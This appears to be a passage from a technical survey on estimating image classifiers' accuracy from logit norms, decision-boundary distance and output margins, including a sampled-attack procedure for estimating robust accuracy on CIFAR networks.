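Logit-norm methods summarise the class scores of all the new images in a single number. MaNo (2024), cited in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), normalises each image's scores and then computes the norm of the whole table of scores across images and classes. The norm is large when one class clearly leads for most images. For example, with three classes, the squares of the normalised scores 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 add up to 0.96, while the squares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 add up to 0.34.

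None of these methods measures distance to the boundary in the input space. Logit-norm methods come closest. A network's last layer is linear, so the difference between two classes' logits is proportional to the distance from their boundary in the space of features that enter that layer. Projection Norm measures the distance between two sets of weights.

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to test boundary distance directly against Projection Norm or confidence thresholds. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) groups existing estimators by whether they use agreement between predictions, confidence, or shifts in how often each class is predicted, and does not include boundary distance among these signals. The nearest evidence is the study of photomontage detectors, in which versions with larger hidden margins generally lost less accuracy when photographs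 were processed.

A simple test could use labelled images to choose a threshold on boundary distance, as the confidence methods do, and then count how many new images lie farther from the boundary than that threshold. The estimate might work because misclassified images tend to lie closer to the boundary, but finding each distance would take more computation than getting a confidence score.

### Estimating robust accuracy from output margins

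*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* tested margin consistency, the property that lets the output margin substitute for boundary distance, on 32 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Kendall's correlation between the output margin and boundary distance was between 0.68 and 0.85 in 30 of the networks, but 0.28 and 0.43 in the other two.

Margin consistency makes it cheaper to estimate robust accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly even under attacks of a given size. For a test set of 10,000 images, the procedure is:

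1. Attack 500 random images to find their boundary distances.
2. Choose the output margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy on those 500.
3. Count how many of the 10,000 images the network labels correctly with an output margin above the threshold.

The estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for the strongly consistent networks and inaccurate for the two exceptions. For some networks, 100 attacked images were enough. However, attacking 500 random images and counting how many are still classified correctly already gives a standard error of about 2.2 points when robust accuracy is near 50%, so the output margins are useful only if they improve on that.

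Each network also needs its own threshold. On CIFAR-10, the output margin below which 95% of the vulnerable images fell ranged from 1.2 to 11.0 across networks. The same output margin can therefore correspond to very different boundary distances, so average output margin cannot replace average distance when comparing networks.

This procedure estimates robust accuracy but gives little information about clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed images that a network labels correctly. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had similar robust accuracies, 51% and 49%, but their clean accuracies were 80% and 87%, so the first made about 1.5 times as many errors on unperturbed images as the second.
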